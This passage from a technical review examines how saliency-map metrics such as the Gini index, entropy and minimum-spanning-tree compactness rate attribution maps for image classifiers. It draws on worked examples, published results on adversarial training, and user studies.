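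Chalasani and colleagues tested the idea more widely, on three image datasets and two tabular datasets, one of mushrooms and one of emails. They compared adversarial training with ℓ1 regularisation, a standard technique that penalises large weights. The table gives the average rise in the Gini index of Integrated Gradients maps and the accuracy lost, both relative to ordinary training.

| Data set | Adversarial: Gini gain | Adversarial: accuracy lost | ℓ1: Gini gain | ℓ1: accuracy lost |
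|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.06 | 0.8% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.06 | 4.7% | 0.008 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (photos) | 0.081 | 0.57% | 0.022 | 1.51% |
| Mushroom | 0.06 | 2.5% | 0.06 | 2.6% |
| Spambase | 0.17 | 0.9% | 0.15 | 0.1% |

Penalising weights worked almost as well as adversarial training on the two tabular datasets, where the classifiers were one-layer networks, but had much less effect on images, where the networks were deep. Small weights evidently don't guarantee concentrated maps in networks with several layers. The gains from adversarial training were modest, and the paper's claim of little or no loss in accuracy fits CIFAR-10 much better than Fashion-MNIST.

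The researchers report gains in the Gini index rather than absolute values because the absolute values depend heavily on the images. MNIST digits are mostly black, and Integrated Gradients with a black reference image gives every black pixel a score of zero. If 80% of an image is black, the Gini index of its attribution map is at least 0.8 for any network. A high average on such a dataset may therefore mainly reflect how much of each image is black.

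### Stability, accuracy and human ratings

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) repeated the comparison and also measured how stable the maps were. For each of three image collections, they trained one network normally, one adversarially, and one adversarially with an extra block that blurs the network's internal feature maps. Each result is an average over 1,000 test images that all three networks classified correctly.

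They measured stability in two ways. Input-side stability is how similar the map stays when they add random noise to the image. Relative output stability (ROS) compares the change in the map with the change in the logits, and a lower value is better.

| Data set and method | Gini: normal | Gini: adversarial | Gini: with blurring | ROS: normal | ROS: adversarial | ROS: with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
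| Fashion-MNIST, gradient | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Integrated Gradients | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 7.26 | 9.19 | 8.56 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 4.25 | 4.48 | 4.36 |
| ImageNette, gradient | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| ImageNette, Integrated Gradients | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 5.56 | 5.60 | 5.57 |

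Adversarial training raised the Gini index but worsened ROS in every row. It also made the maps more stable under noise. Bhusal and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, in which a map can change noticeably although the logits hardly do. Part of the effect may come from how ROS is calculated, because adversarial training is meant to keep the output steady, and the same change in the map gives a worse ratio when the logits change less. Blurring the feature maps recovered some of the lost output stability and kept most of the increase in the Gini index.

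The loss of accuracy was much larger than in the earlier study, at 10.0 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST, 10.4 on CIFAR-10 and 25.5 on ImageNette, a small selection of ImageNet classes. On CIFAR-10, the likely reason is the strength of the attack, since Bhusal and colleagues allowed changes about 25 times as large as those Chalasani and colleagues used. Attack strength explains the ImageNette loss less well, because the attack there was weak. That large loss came with a Gini gain of only 0.02 to 0.03.

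The researchers also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate gradient maps on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating for giving sufficient information was 2.08 for maps from the normally trained networks, 2.99 for those from the adversarially trained networks and 3.33 for those from the networks with blurring. When participants saw all three maps side by side, 58% found the one from the network with blurring easiest to understand, 27% chose the one from the adversarially trained network and 15% chose the one from the normally trained network.

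This supports the view that people dislike very noisy maps. But the two adversarially trained networks had almost the same Gini index, and participants still preferred one of them by about two to one. Some called the maps from plain adversarial training "sharper but incomplete" and complained that they left out structure around the object. The index doesn't capture the difference these participants noticed.

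### Concentration that comes from the model

Both studies kept the attribution method the same, so the rise in the Gini index came from the network. This effect can match or exceed the difference between methods. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the Gini index of gradient maps by 0.19, whereas switching from the gradient to Integrated Gradients on the normal network raised it by 0.12. On ImageNette, adversarial training changed the index by 0.02, and the choice of method again changed it by 0.12.

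A recent theory suggests why the details of training matter. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) studied networks with one hidden layer, in the limit of ever more data and neurons and ever weaker attacks. They proved that a close variant of adversarial training leads to a classifier that fits the data as well as possible while keeping its complexity and the average size of its gradient small. The type of attack determines how that size is measured. It is the sum of the absolute gradient values if the attack may change every pixel by up to ε, and the Euclidean length of the gradient if the attack is limited in the Euclidean length of its overall change to the image.

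Only the sum favours gradients concentrated on a few pixels. The gradients (2, 0) and (1.41, 1.41) have the same Euclidean length, so the second kind of attack gives no reason to prefer either. Their sums are 2 and 2.83, so the first kind favours (2, 0), which is nonzero at only one pixel.

Experiments with deep networks support this. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Lunk and colleagues found that stronger pixel-by-pixel attacks during training raised the Hoyer measure of the gradient maps. In their control experiments, neither attacks limited by Euclidean length nor weight decay, which penalises large weights, raised it. They also counted the gradient values below various thresholds, but this is weaker evidence because adversarial training shrank the whole gradient. Many values would have dropped below a fixed threshold even if their relative sizes had stayed the same.

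The Gini index may well be higher after adversarial training because the new network depends on fewer pixels. The increase would then reflect a change in the network rather than a better attribution method. A fair comparison of methods therefore has to use the same network and images.

A comparison also has to use the same measure, which is difficult because papers name the measures inconsistently. Chalasani and colleagues call the Gini index a measure of "sparseness", and Bhusal and colleagues call it "sparsity". Lunk and colleagues use "sparsity" for the Hoyer measure and for their threshold counts. The Gini index is also called "compactness", which is slightly misleading because it suggests that the highlighted pixels lie close together.

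### When the evidence is spread over the whole image

Many papers treat a more concentrated map as a better one. *H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) presents sparser and more faithful maps as advantages of its attribution method. The usual justification is that people need short explanations. Chalasani and colleagues give the example of a loan decision, where customers and regulators want to know the few reasons that mattered, without irrelevant details.

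This works if the decision really depended on a few things. Suppose instead that a classifier recognises fabrics by their weave, and the weave covers the whole picture. In a four-pixel version, every pixel has the same weight:

f(x) = 2.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ + 2.5x₃ + 2.5x₄

For an all-white image, the output is 10 and each pixel contributes 2.5. The correct map is therefore (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5), which has a Gini index of 0, the worst possible value if higher is better. The map (10, 0, 0, 0) also sums to 10 and has the maximum Gini index of 0.75, but it assigns 0 to three pixels that each lower the output by 2.5 when blacked out. The Gini index therefore ranks the wrong map first. The deletion score would not reveal the error, because every order of removal gives the same area.

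Real classifiers are unlikely to spread their evidence this evenly, but the problem doesn't require perfect evenness. Samek and colleagues suspected in 2015 that cluttered scenes contain evidence almost everywhere. If so, a method that correctly marks all of it will have a lower Gini index than one that leaves half of it out.

Chalasani and colleagues define sparseness as the requirement that irrelevant or weakly relevant inputs should have negligible attributions. The flat map of the fabric meets this requirement because every pixel of the fabric is relevant. The Gini index cannot check the requirement on a real network, because it uses only the map and the check depends on knowing which pixels are irrelevant.

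Researchers can also inflate the index without improving the map. For example, raising Map A's scores to the tenth power increases its index from 0.25 to 0.72, close to the maximum, without changing the ranking of the pixels.

In the original four-pixel example, Map A gives the correct contributions, so 0.25 is the correct amount of concentration. Map B is too concentrated, at 0.52, and the simplified RISE map is not concentrated enough, at 0.05. For a deep network, nobody knows the correct value, so a higher Gini index could be closer to it or further from it. If two maps of the same prediction are about equally faithful, the more concentrated one is probably easier to read, which is a reasonable ground for preferring it.

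## Entropy as a measure of complexity, and where it disagrees with the Gini index

Entropy, like the Gini index, measures how evenly a map spreads its attribution over the pixels. It comes from information theory, where it measures how uncertain the outcome of a random draw is. In *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020) proposed it as a measure of an explanation's complexity. They argue that people can't process much information at once, so an explanation that uses every input may be too hard to understand even if it is faithful.

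### Definition and range

The calculation first divides each absolute score by the sum of all absolute scores, which gives pixel i's share of the attribution:

p_i = |a_i| / Σ_j |a_j|

The complexity is the Shannon entropy of these shares:

H = −Σ_i p_i ln p_i

A pixel with a share of zero adds nothing, and a lower H means more concentrated attribution. Map A has the shares 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so

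H = 0.367 + 0.361 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 1.280

Map B has an entropy of 0.887. Map C has the same entropy as Map A because the order of the pixels doesn't matter.

H is 0 when one pixel has all the attribution and reaches its maximum, ln d, when all d pixels have equal scores. The maximum is 1.386 for four pixels and 10.82 for 224 × 224 pixels. The correct map of the fabric classifier has four equal scores, so it gets the worst possible value here too. Bhatt and colleagues accept this, calling such a map complex "even if it is faithful".

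Preprocessing a map affects its entropy, as it does its Gini index. Xplique's *Complexity*, a documentation page for a library of attribution methods and metrics, explains that the program averages the colour channels first. Positive and negative scores in the same pixel can therefore cancel before the program takes absolute values. Rescaling a map for display also changes its entropy, and subtracting the minimum from the simplified RISE map lowers it from 1.382 to 1.011.

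### The effective number of pixels

If a map spreads its attribution evenly over k pixels and is zero elsewhere, its entropy H is ln k, so exp(H) = k. For an uneven map, exp(H) is the number of equally scored pixels that would have the same entropy. This effective number is about 3.6 for Map A and 2.4 for Map B. *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (2025) uses the same conversion to count the cues that contribute to a prediction. It uses base-2 logarithms, so it computes 2^H, which gives the same number.

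The effective number is easier to compare with the Gini index than the entropy itself. Here are the values for a 224 × 224 map that spreads its attribution evenly over part of the image:

| Part of the image | Gini index | Entropy | Effective number of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0 | 10.82 | 50,176 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 10.13 | 25,088 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 8.52 | 5,018 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 6.22 | 502 |
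| One pixel | 0.99998 | 0 | 1 |

The Gini index is nearly the same for a map that marks 502 pixels and one that marks a single pixel, but their entropies differ greatly. Shrinking the marked area from the whole image to half of it raises the Gini index by half its range but lowers the entropy by only 0.69.

The effective number does not measure how many pixels the classifier needs. Nguyen and Martínez define a closer measure, "effective complexity", in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (2020). It is the smallest number of top-ranked inputs that must stay for the model's expected loss to remain within a chosen tolerance. Suppose the four-pixel classifier's output may fall by at most 3 when the removed pixels turn black. Maps A and C both have an effective number of 3.6. Under Map A, keeping the top two pixels is enough, because the output is still 7. Under Map C, all four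 must stay, because the top three give only 6. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) calls the two measures "entropy-complexity" and "effective-complexity".

### Combining maps to lower their complexity

Bhatt and colleagues also looked for ways to combine the maps of several attribution methods into a simpler one. Plain averaging can produce a map that is more complex than the originals. In their example, the two-pixel maps (−1, 0) and (0, 1) each have an entropy of 0, but their average, (−0.5, 0.5), has an entropy of ln 2, the maximum for two pixels.

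They therefore tried two search procedures. The first, similar to gradient descent, starts from each map and moves its scores towards the average of all the maps, one pixel at a time, keeping only moves that lower the entropy. It also starts from the average and moves towards each map, and takes the best result. The second, region shrinking, finds the lowest-entropy weighted average of each pair of maps, then repeats the search with these new maps.

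They illustrated the procedures on one handwritten digit from MNIST. The best single method was DeepLift, which compares the network's activations with those for a reference image.

| Map | Entropy |
|---|---|
| DeepLift | 3.688 |
| Weighted average of the methods | 3.685 |
| Gradient-descent procedure | 3.575 |
| Region shrinking | 3.208 |

If these entropies use natural logarithms, as in the definition, region shrinking lowers the effective number of pixels from 40 to 25, out of the image's 784. But the base is uncertain, because the paper reports an entropy of 1.36 ± 0.36 for Iris, a data set with four measurements per flower. The natural-log entropy of four scores can't exceed 1.386, so entropies averaging 1.36 can't have a standard deviation above 0.19. Either the ± isn't a standard deviation or the computation used base 2. With base 2, the effective number for the digit falls from 13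 to 9.

Region shrinking can lower the entropy below that of both maps only if scores of opposite sign cancel. Entropy is a concave function of the shares, so if neither map has negative scores, no weighted average of the two can have a lower entropy than both. When the signs differ, the average can have a lower entropy. For example, (3, 1) and (3, −1) each have an entropy of 0.56, and their average, (3, 0), has an entropy of 0. The combined map gives the second pixel a score of zero, although both methods gave it a nonzero score.

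This may be sensible if the disagreement is noise, but it can also discard a relevant pixel. Bhatt and colleagues optimised one criterion at a time, so the digit example has no faithfulness scores to show which happened. They also note that an image's attribution would have the lowest possible complexity if it were all on a single pixel, and that this kind of optimisation may suit tabular data better.

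Another experiment in the paper shows that stability and low complexity can conflict. The explanation for each case was an average of the explanations of similar training cases, with more weight on closer ones. This averaging reduced sensitivity, the average change in the explanation between nearby inputs, on all three data sets.

| Data set | Sensitivity: before, after | Entropy: before, after |
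|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | 0.16, 0.07 | 1.94, 1.93 |
| Iris (flowers) | 0.22, 0.13 | 1.36, 1.24 |
| MIMIC (hospital patients) | 0.47, 0.31 | 2.33, 2.61 |

Entropy clearly rose only on MIMIC, which means the explanations became more complex there. It fell on the other two datasets, but only slightly compared with the reported spread of 0.24 to 0.36.

### Other entropies in the same literature

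Papers on attribution maps also use "entropy" to mean the variety of grey levels in a map, the uncertainty of a prediction, or the amount of information in an image. These quantities can rise when the complexity defined above falls, and vice versa.

The histogram entropy is computed from the map as a greyscale image. It equals −Σ q_ℓ log₂ q_ℓ, where q_ℓ is the fraction of pixels with grey level ℓ, and lies between 0 and 8 bits for 256 levels. A flat map has only one grey level, so its histogram entropy is 0, the minimum, although its complexity is at the maximum. Maps A and B each have four different levels, and both have a histogram entropy of 2 bits. *Semiotic Aggregation in Deep Learning* (2021) applies this kind of entropy to Grad-CAM maps and extends it to pairs of grey levels a given distance apart.

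Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, computed entropy and the Gini index on the same 8-bit grey images. On ResNet101, the two measures ranked three of the six methods tested in exactly opposite orders.

| Method | Complexity divided by ln d | Histogram entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.9980 | 4.600 |
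| Integrated Gradients | 0.9976 | 5.937 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.9968 | 6.675 |

The likely reason is the conversion to grey. If the program draws a score of zero as mid-grey, a map that is mostly zero becomes a mostly uniform grey picture. Its histogram entropy is then low, but its complexity is close to the maximum because every background pixel counts as a contribution.

The Gini index of Guided Integrated Gradients in the same experiment was 0.80. A 224 × 224 map with that Gini index can't have a complexity above 0.88 times ln d, so the two values can't come from the same array. Myana and colleagues state that they computed the Gini index on a different version of the map. A comparison of the two metrics on real maps is hard to interpret unless both are computed on the same array.

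The entropy of the classifier's prediction, −Σ_c P_c ln P_c over the class probabilities, doesn't depend on the map. It is high when the probability is spread across several classes. In the three-class example with logits 2, 1 and 0, it is 0.83, and it falls to 0.52 when the second logit drops to −1. Perez, Skalski and colleagues (2021), in *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models*, use this entropy as the output that a map should explain. For one image from a cats-and-dogs dataset, their map of the uncertainty highlighted a leash and a human hand.

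Perez and colleagues also estimate how much information an image contains from the size of its compressed file. When they gradually blur an image or restore it from a blurred copy, they use this estimate as the horizontal axis instead of the share of pixels changed. They measure the file size of the altered image, whereas Samek and colleagues reported file sizes for their heatmaps. Unlike the complexity, a heatmap's file size would change if someone shuffled its pixels.

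### When the two metrics must agree

The Gini index and the entropy agree on which of two maps is more concentrated if the maps have the same number of pixels and one map's Lorenz curve lies below the other's. The curves may touch but must not cross. By a theorem of Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya, the less concentrated map can then be turned into the more concentrated one, up to a rearrangement of its pixels, by repeatedly transferring score from lower-scored to higher-scored pixels. Each transfer raises the Gini index and lowers the entropy.

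Map B's curve lies below Map A's, so the theorem applies. Moving 0.03 from pixel 2, 0.12 from pixel 3 and 0.09 from pixel 4 to pixel 1 turns Map A's shares into Map B's, which are 0.64, 0.27, 0.08 and 0.01. Map B therefore has the higher Gini index and the lower entropy.

### When the Lorenz curves cross

If the curves cross, neither map can be turned into the other by concentrating transfers alone, and the metrics can disagree. Take two new maps:

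| | Map D | Map E |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | 0.79, 0.07, 0.07, 0.07 | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 |
| Lorenz curve at 25%, 50%, 75% | 0.07, 0.14, 0.21 | 0, 0, 0.50 |
| Gini index | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Entropy | 0.745 | 0.693 |
| Effective number of pixels | 2.1 | 2 |

Map E's curve is lower at 25% and 50%, and Map D's is lower at 75%. Map D is more concentrated by the Gini index, but Map E is more concentrated by entropy.

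Changing Map E into Map D in two steps shows where the disagreement comes from. Moving 0.29 from pixel 2 to pixel 1 gives (0.79, 0.21, 0, 0), which is more concentrated by both metrics. Spreading 0.14 from pixel 2 over the two empty pixels then gives Map D and reverses part of that increase in concentration.

| Step | Change in Gini index | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrate on pixel 1 | +0.145 | −0.179 |
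| Spread to the empty pixels | −0.105 | +0.231 |
| Total | +0.040 | +0.052 |

Entropy and the Gini index can disagree because they weigh transfers of attribution between pixels differently. Suppose a small amount δ moves from the pixel with the k-th smallest share to the one with the j-th smallest, where j < k, without changing the order of the pixels. The Gini index falls by 2δ(k − j)/d, which depends only on the difference in rank for a given δ. The entropy rises by about δ ln(p_k/p_j), which depends on the ratio of the two shares. This ratio is very large when the receiving pixel has almost no attribution, so the entropy rises sharply.

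A faint background can also affect the Gini index more than entropy, because the background of a full-size image can contain tens of thousands of pixels, which makes the differences in rank large. Suppose a 224 × 224 map puts 90% of its attribution evenly on 1% of the pixels and spreads the other 10% evenly over the rest. Its Gini index is 0.89, the same as an even spread over 11% of the image. Its entropy is 7.00, the same as an even spread over only 2.2%. Without the faint background, both equivalent areas would be 1% of the image.

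The Gini index and entropy can agree even when the curves cross. If Map D had the shares 0.91, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.03, its curve would still cross Map E's, but it would be more concentrated than Map E by both its Gini index (0.66) and its entropy (0.40).

When the metrics disagree, neither reliably identifies the correct map. For an all-white image and the classifier f(x) = 5x₁ + 5x₂, Map E has the correct shares, but the Gini index ranks Map D as better. For f(x) = 7.9x₁ + 0.7x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.7x₄, Map D is correct, but entropy ranks Map E as better.

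### Enlarging and padding a map

The agreement result holds only for maps with the same number of pixels. Two ordinary operations, enlarging a map and adding empty borders, change that number and affect the metrics differently.

Suppose a network produces a 7 × 7 map and a program enlarges it to 224 × 224 by copying each cell into a block of 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels. The Lorenz curve stays the same, so the Gini index does too. Each share p becomes 1,024 shares of p/1,024, and the entropy becomes

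H_new = −Σ_i 1,024 × (p_i/1,024) × ln(p_i/1,024) = H + ln 1,024 = H + 6.93

The enlarged map's entropy therefore cannot be below 6.93, even if a single cell holds all the attribution, while a gradient map of the same size can have an entropy of 0. Comparing raw entropies thus penalizes coarse methods such as Grad-CAM for their resolution alone. With bilinear interpolation, which is more common, the entropy increase is not exactly 6.93, and the Gini index also changes somewhat because blending creates new values.

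Padding has the opposite effect. Adding four zero-scored pixels to Map A leaves its entropy at 1.280, because zero scores add nothing to the sum. The Gini index rises from 0.25 to 0.625, because the same attribution now lies on a smaller fraction of the image. This can happen when a program adds black bars to make a photograph square and the attribution method gives them a score of zero.

Entropy meets Hurley and Rickard's Robin Hood and Scaling criteria but fails Cloning and Babies. These failures are faults only if concentration means the share of the image that holds the attribution. If it means the number of pixels a viewer has to take in, one might reasonably expect the measure to change when the image is enlarged and stay the same when empty borders are added.

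### What dividing by ln d repairs

Many papers divide the entropy by its maximum, ln d, so that it runs from 0 to 1. The result does not depend on the base of the logarithm, and a perfectly flat map scores 1 whatever its size. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that read documents, normalises the entropy because its samples have different numbers of features. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cuts the lists of scores for each text to the same length before comparing them, for the same reason.

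Division doesn't change the ranking of maps of the same size. It gives maps of different sizes the same maximum score, but enlarging a map still changes its score, and padding now changes it too. The table includes a 7 × 7 map that spreads its attribution evenly over seven cells. The last column of the table gives the effective number of pixels divided by d.

| Map | Gini index | Entropy | Entropy / ln d | exp(H) / d |
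|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 map | 0.86 | 1.95 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| The same map copied to 224 × 224 | 0.86 | 8.88 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| Map A | 0.25 | 1.28 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Map A with four empty pixels | 0.625 | 1.28 | 0.62 | 0.45 |

Dividing the effective number by d removes the effect of enlarging by copying. This is equivalent to subtracting ln d from the entropy instead of dividing the entropy by ln d, and economists use ln d − H as a measure of inequality, the Theil index. The resulting share agrees with the Gini index on the direction in which padding changes concentration, but it still disagrees on Maps D and E, because they have the same number of pixels and subtracting ln d can't change their order.

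Normalised entropies of large maps also tend to be close to 1. A map that spreads attribution evenly over half of a 224 × 224 image still scores 0.94. In *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP*, Bok, Waseda and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with maps for systems that match brain scans to the pictures a person was viewing. They compared the image network CLIP with four adversarially trained versions. The average normalised entropy was between 0.986 and 0.991 for every network and test subject, and they concluded that it did not distinguish the networks. The Gini indices of individual maps ranged from 0.033 to 0.694.

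The narrow range of normalised entropies hides large differences between maps. For a 224 × 224 map, a normalised entropy of 0.99 corresponds to an effective number of pixels equal to 90% of the total, and 0.91, the lowest value for any map in the study, corresponds to 38%. Reporting the effective number would have made these differences visible.

Bok and colleagues then shrank the maps by keeping only the highest score in each block. The average entropy stayed fairly stable for CLIP but fell for the adversarially trained networks. Dividing entropy by its maximum can cause part of such a fall. An even spread over half the image scores 0.94 at 224 × 224 but about 0.82 at 7 × 7, although the proportion covered is the same. The Gini index does not have this flaw and showed a similar contrast between the networks, so the division is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

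## The position of highlighted pixels and the use people make of a map

Shuffling a map's pixels does not change its Gini index or the entropy proposed by Bhatt and colleagues, so neither metric depends on where the highlighted pixels are.

Suppose three maps of a 224 × 224 image each give 1,024 pixels a score of 1 and all others 0. In the first map, the marked pixels form a solid 32 × 32 square. In the second, half of that square is at the left edge of the image and half at the right. The third map marks every seventh pixel in every seventh row, so the marked pixels are spread across the whole image. All three maps have a Gini index of 0.98 and an entropy of 6.93, although they would look very different to a viewer.

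### Minimum Spanning Tree Compactness

Mesgari, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Compactness as a Complementary Criterion for Explanation Quality*, propose a score that does depend on position, which they call Minimum Spanning Tree Compactness (MST-C). It takes six steps:

1. Take the absolute scores and select the highest fifth of the pixels, about 10,035 of the 50,176 in a 224 × 224 image.
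2. Link each selected pixel to its 500 nearest selected neighbours.
3. Keep only the links that connect all the selected pixels with the smallest total length L. These links form the minimum spanning tree.
4. Divide the number of selected pixels, n, by L. This is the cohesion, which is close to 1 when the pixels touch and lower when there are gaps between them.
5. Draw the convex hull, the outline a rubber band would make around the selected pixels, and measure its area A. The "spread" is 1/√A, so a higher value means that the pixels cover a smaller area.
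6. Multiply the two:

MST-C = (n / L) × (1 / √A)

They also multiply the result by the length of the image diagonal, about 317 pixels. Their printed scores are about 100 times larger than that product, so the table below includes this factor too, with the 1,024 marked pixels as the selection.

| Map | Gini index | Entropy | Cohesion | √A | MST-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One square | 0.98 | 6.93 | 1.00 | 31 | 1,023 |
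| Two halves | 0.98 | 6.93 | 0.84 | 83 | 321 |
| Scattered dots | 0.98 | 6.93 | 0.14 | 217 | 21 |

MST-C clearly separates the square from the dots, but it gives the two halves less than a third of the square's score, although they are almost as easy to read. If a classifier relies on two objects on opposite sides of a photograph, the correct map will score worse than a map that leaves out one of them.

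### Results on real maps

Mesgari and colleagues computed MST-C for 250 images from PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of everyday scenes with 20 kinds of object. They used three networks: ResNet34 and VGG-16, both trained on labelled images, and SimCLR, which learns from images without labels. These are some of the averages for ResNet34:

| Method | MST-C | Tree length L | √A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 265 | 10,052 | 124 |
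| Relevance propagation, flat rule in first layer | 145 | 10,873 | 203 |
| Relevance propagation, ε rule throughout | 131 | 11,561 | 210 |
| GradientSHAP | 116 | 12,470 | 220 |
| Integrated Gradients | 116 | 12,463 | 220 |

GradientSHAP is a method related to Integrated Gradients that uses random sampling. The flat rule shares relevance equally among the pixels that feed a neuron, which blurs the map. The paper labels the last column as the hull's area, but an area of 220 couldn't contain 10,035 pixels, so the values must be square roots of the area.

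Most of Grad-CAM's lead over Integrated Gradients comes from the hull, since √A is 1.8 times as large for Integrated Gradients and the tree is only 1.2 times as long. However, the Grad-CAM figures for ResNet34 are inconsistent. A tree that joins 10,035 pixels must have a length of at least 10,034, so an average of 10,052 is incompatible with the reported standard deviation of 3,066. The number of selected pixels must have varied between images, although the paper describes it as constant. Ties among Grad-CAM's many zero values could have caused this. Grad-CAM also leads on VGG-16, by 198 to 118, and the figures for that model don't have this inconsistency.

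A method can score highly because of how it builds its maps. Grad-CAM enlarges a coarse grid, typically 7 × 7 here, so its highlighted pixels necessarily form blobs. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue that such smoothing makes maps less faithful, because networks sometimes rely on individual pixels. For relevance propagation with the ε rule, ResNet34 scored higher than VGG-16 (131 against 119). Mesgari and colleagues attribute this to an artefact of ResNet34's shortcut connections, which breaks the map into isolated clusters.

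MST-C correlated positively with the Gini index, with a correlation of up to 0.85 for relevance propagation with the flat rule on SimCLR. Even then, the Gini index accounts for only about 72% of the variation in MST-C between images. The two measures can agree this well because a real map with a few strong scores, unlike a shuffled one, often has them next to each other.

They found no consistent correlation between compactness and ROAD, the faithfulness test that fills removed pixels from their neighbours, or between compactness and the share of top-ranked pixels inside a human-drawn outline of the object. They conclude that a map can be compact and still be wrong. This is true, but the missing correlation with ROAD supports it less than it seems to. ROAD measures accuracy over a whole test set, and for a single image the prediction at each step is either right or wrong. Such coarse values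 would hide a moderate correlation.

### The limits of the new score

Mesgari and colleagues acknowledge that MST-C favours blobs. They showed this by applying the flat rule to more and more of the network's lower layers, which blurs the map. The score peaked at 308 with ten layers, but they judged by eye that the map with about one layer was best.

The MST-C score also depends on the threshold used to select pixels in the first step. As the threshold was tightened from selecting 90% of the pixels to selecting 10%, the ranking of the methods changed little, but their scores spread out at strict thresholds, and Grad-CAM's rose sharply. Once the pixels are selected, MST-C does not depend on the size of their attribution scores. Two maps that rank the pixels in the same order, as Maps A and B do, therefore get the same MST-C however different their Gini indices are.

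They say that MST-C shows which maps people perceive as legible, but they did not run a user study. Their evidence is their own judgement of example maps.

### Effective complexity and a saturated count

To show that MST-C adds something to existing metrics, Mesgari and colleagues present two maps with almost the same "effective complexity" (50,172 and 50,176) but different MST-C scores (160.6 and 124.9). The comparison is less informative than it looks because the image has 50,176 pixels, so one map has the maximum possible effective complexity and the other is four pixels short of it.

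In its original form, effective complexity is the number of top-ranked inputs needed to keep the expected loss within a tolerance, so it depends on the classifier. *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* computes this loss by fixing those inputs and letting the others vary at random. If the value is low, a person can ignore most of the inputs without misjudging the prediction much.

The software that Mesgari and colleagues used computes a simpler metric than the original. It counts the absolute scores above a threshold and does not run the classifier, according to *A toolkit to evaluate neural network explanations*, the documentation of the Quantus metrics library. With a threshold of 1.5, the count is 3 for both Map A and Map C, although the original metric distinguishes between them. Quantus' implementations may differ from the original definitions, according to the documentation.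 *DocXEval* reports two separate metrics. For one, it removes inputs from the lowest score upwards until the model's output varies too much. The other is the share of scores above a threshold.

With a threshold near zero, nearly every pixel of a dense map is counted, so the count is close to the maximum whatever the map looks like. The two maps are therefore weak evidence of how MST-C relates to effective complexity. Mesgari and colleagues also show pairs of maps with similar Gini indices or entropies, though MST-C differs less within these pairs. They are better evidence, but the effect of shuffling already proves the point.

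### Can people predict the classifier?

If a map helps someone understand a classifier, that person should get better at predicting what the classifier will do. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested this with 1,150 people recruited online, of whom 723 passed the screening.

In each of three sessions, participants studied five images together with the classifier's answers, then guessed its answers for seven new images. One group saw only the images and answers. Six groups also saw attribution maps while studying, with a different method for each group. A control group saw maps of visually striking regions, unrelated to the classifier. Nobody saw a map while guessing, because it could reveal the answer.

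There were three tasks:

- Huskies and wolves: the classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass, and the participants had to discover this.
- Leaves: the classifier told two plant families apart by details that most people don't know.
- Foxes: the classifier, trained on ImageNet, often confused red foxes with kit foxes.

In the husky and fox tasks, the classifier was wrong on half of the images, so participants who always named the correct animal would score 50%. The table gives each group's accuracy divided by the accuracy of the group without maps, over all three sessions. Asterisks mark significant improvements.

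| Maps shown | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM was the most useful method for the huskies. By the last session, people who had seen its maps correctly predicted 84% of the classifier's answers, compared with 63% for those without maps. No method helped people predict its answers for the foxes.

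Colin and colleagues then compared these results with the deletion score and found that it predicted usefulness poorly. Some of the least useful methods had the best deletion scores. Insertion and μFidelity did no better. μFidelity takes random sets of pixels and correlates their total attribution with the fall in output when they are removed.

This is a serious warning against treating a deletion score as a measure of practical value. But the study compared only six methods. With six points, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, so the study could easily miss a moderate relationship within each task. Pooling the tasks doesn't solve this, because deletion scores from different networks are not comparable. These data are too limited to support the suggestion that work on faithfulness may make maps less useful.

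They also measured each map's complexity by its file size as a compressed JPEG. Simpler maps were clearly more useful for the huskies, but the result for the leaves was inconclusive, probably because the two classifiers used different evidence. A background is large, so a coarse map shows it well, whereas the leaf classifier seemed to use veins and edges, which a coarse map blurs. This explanation is tentative because the differences between methods on the leaves were small.

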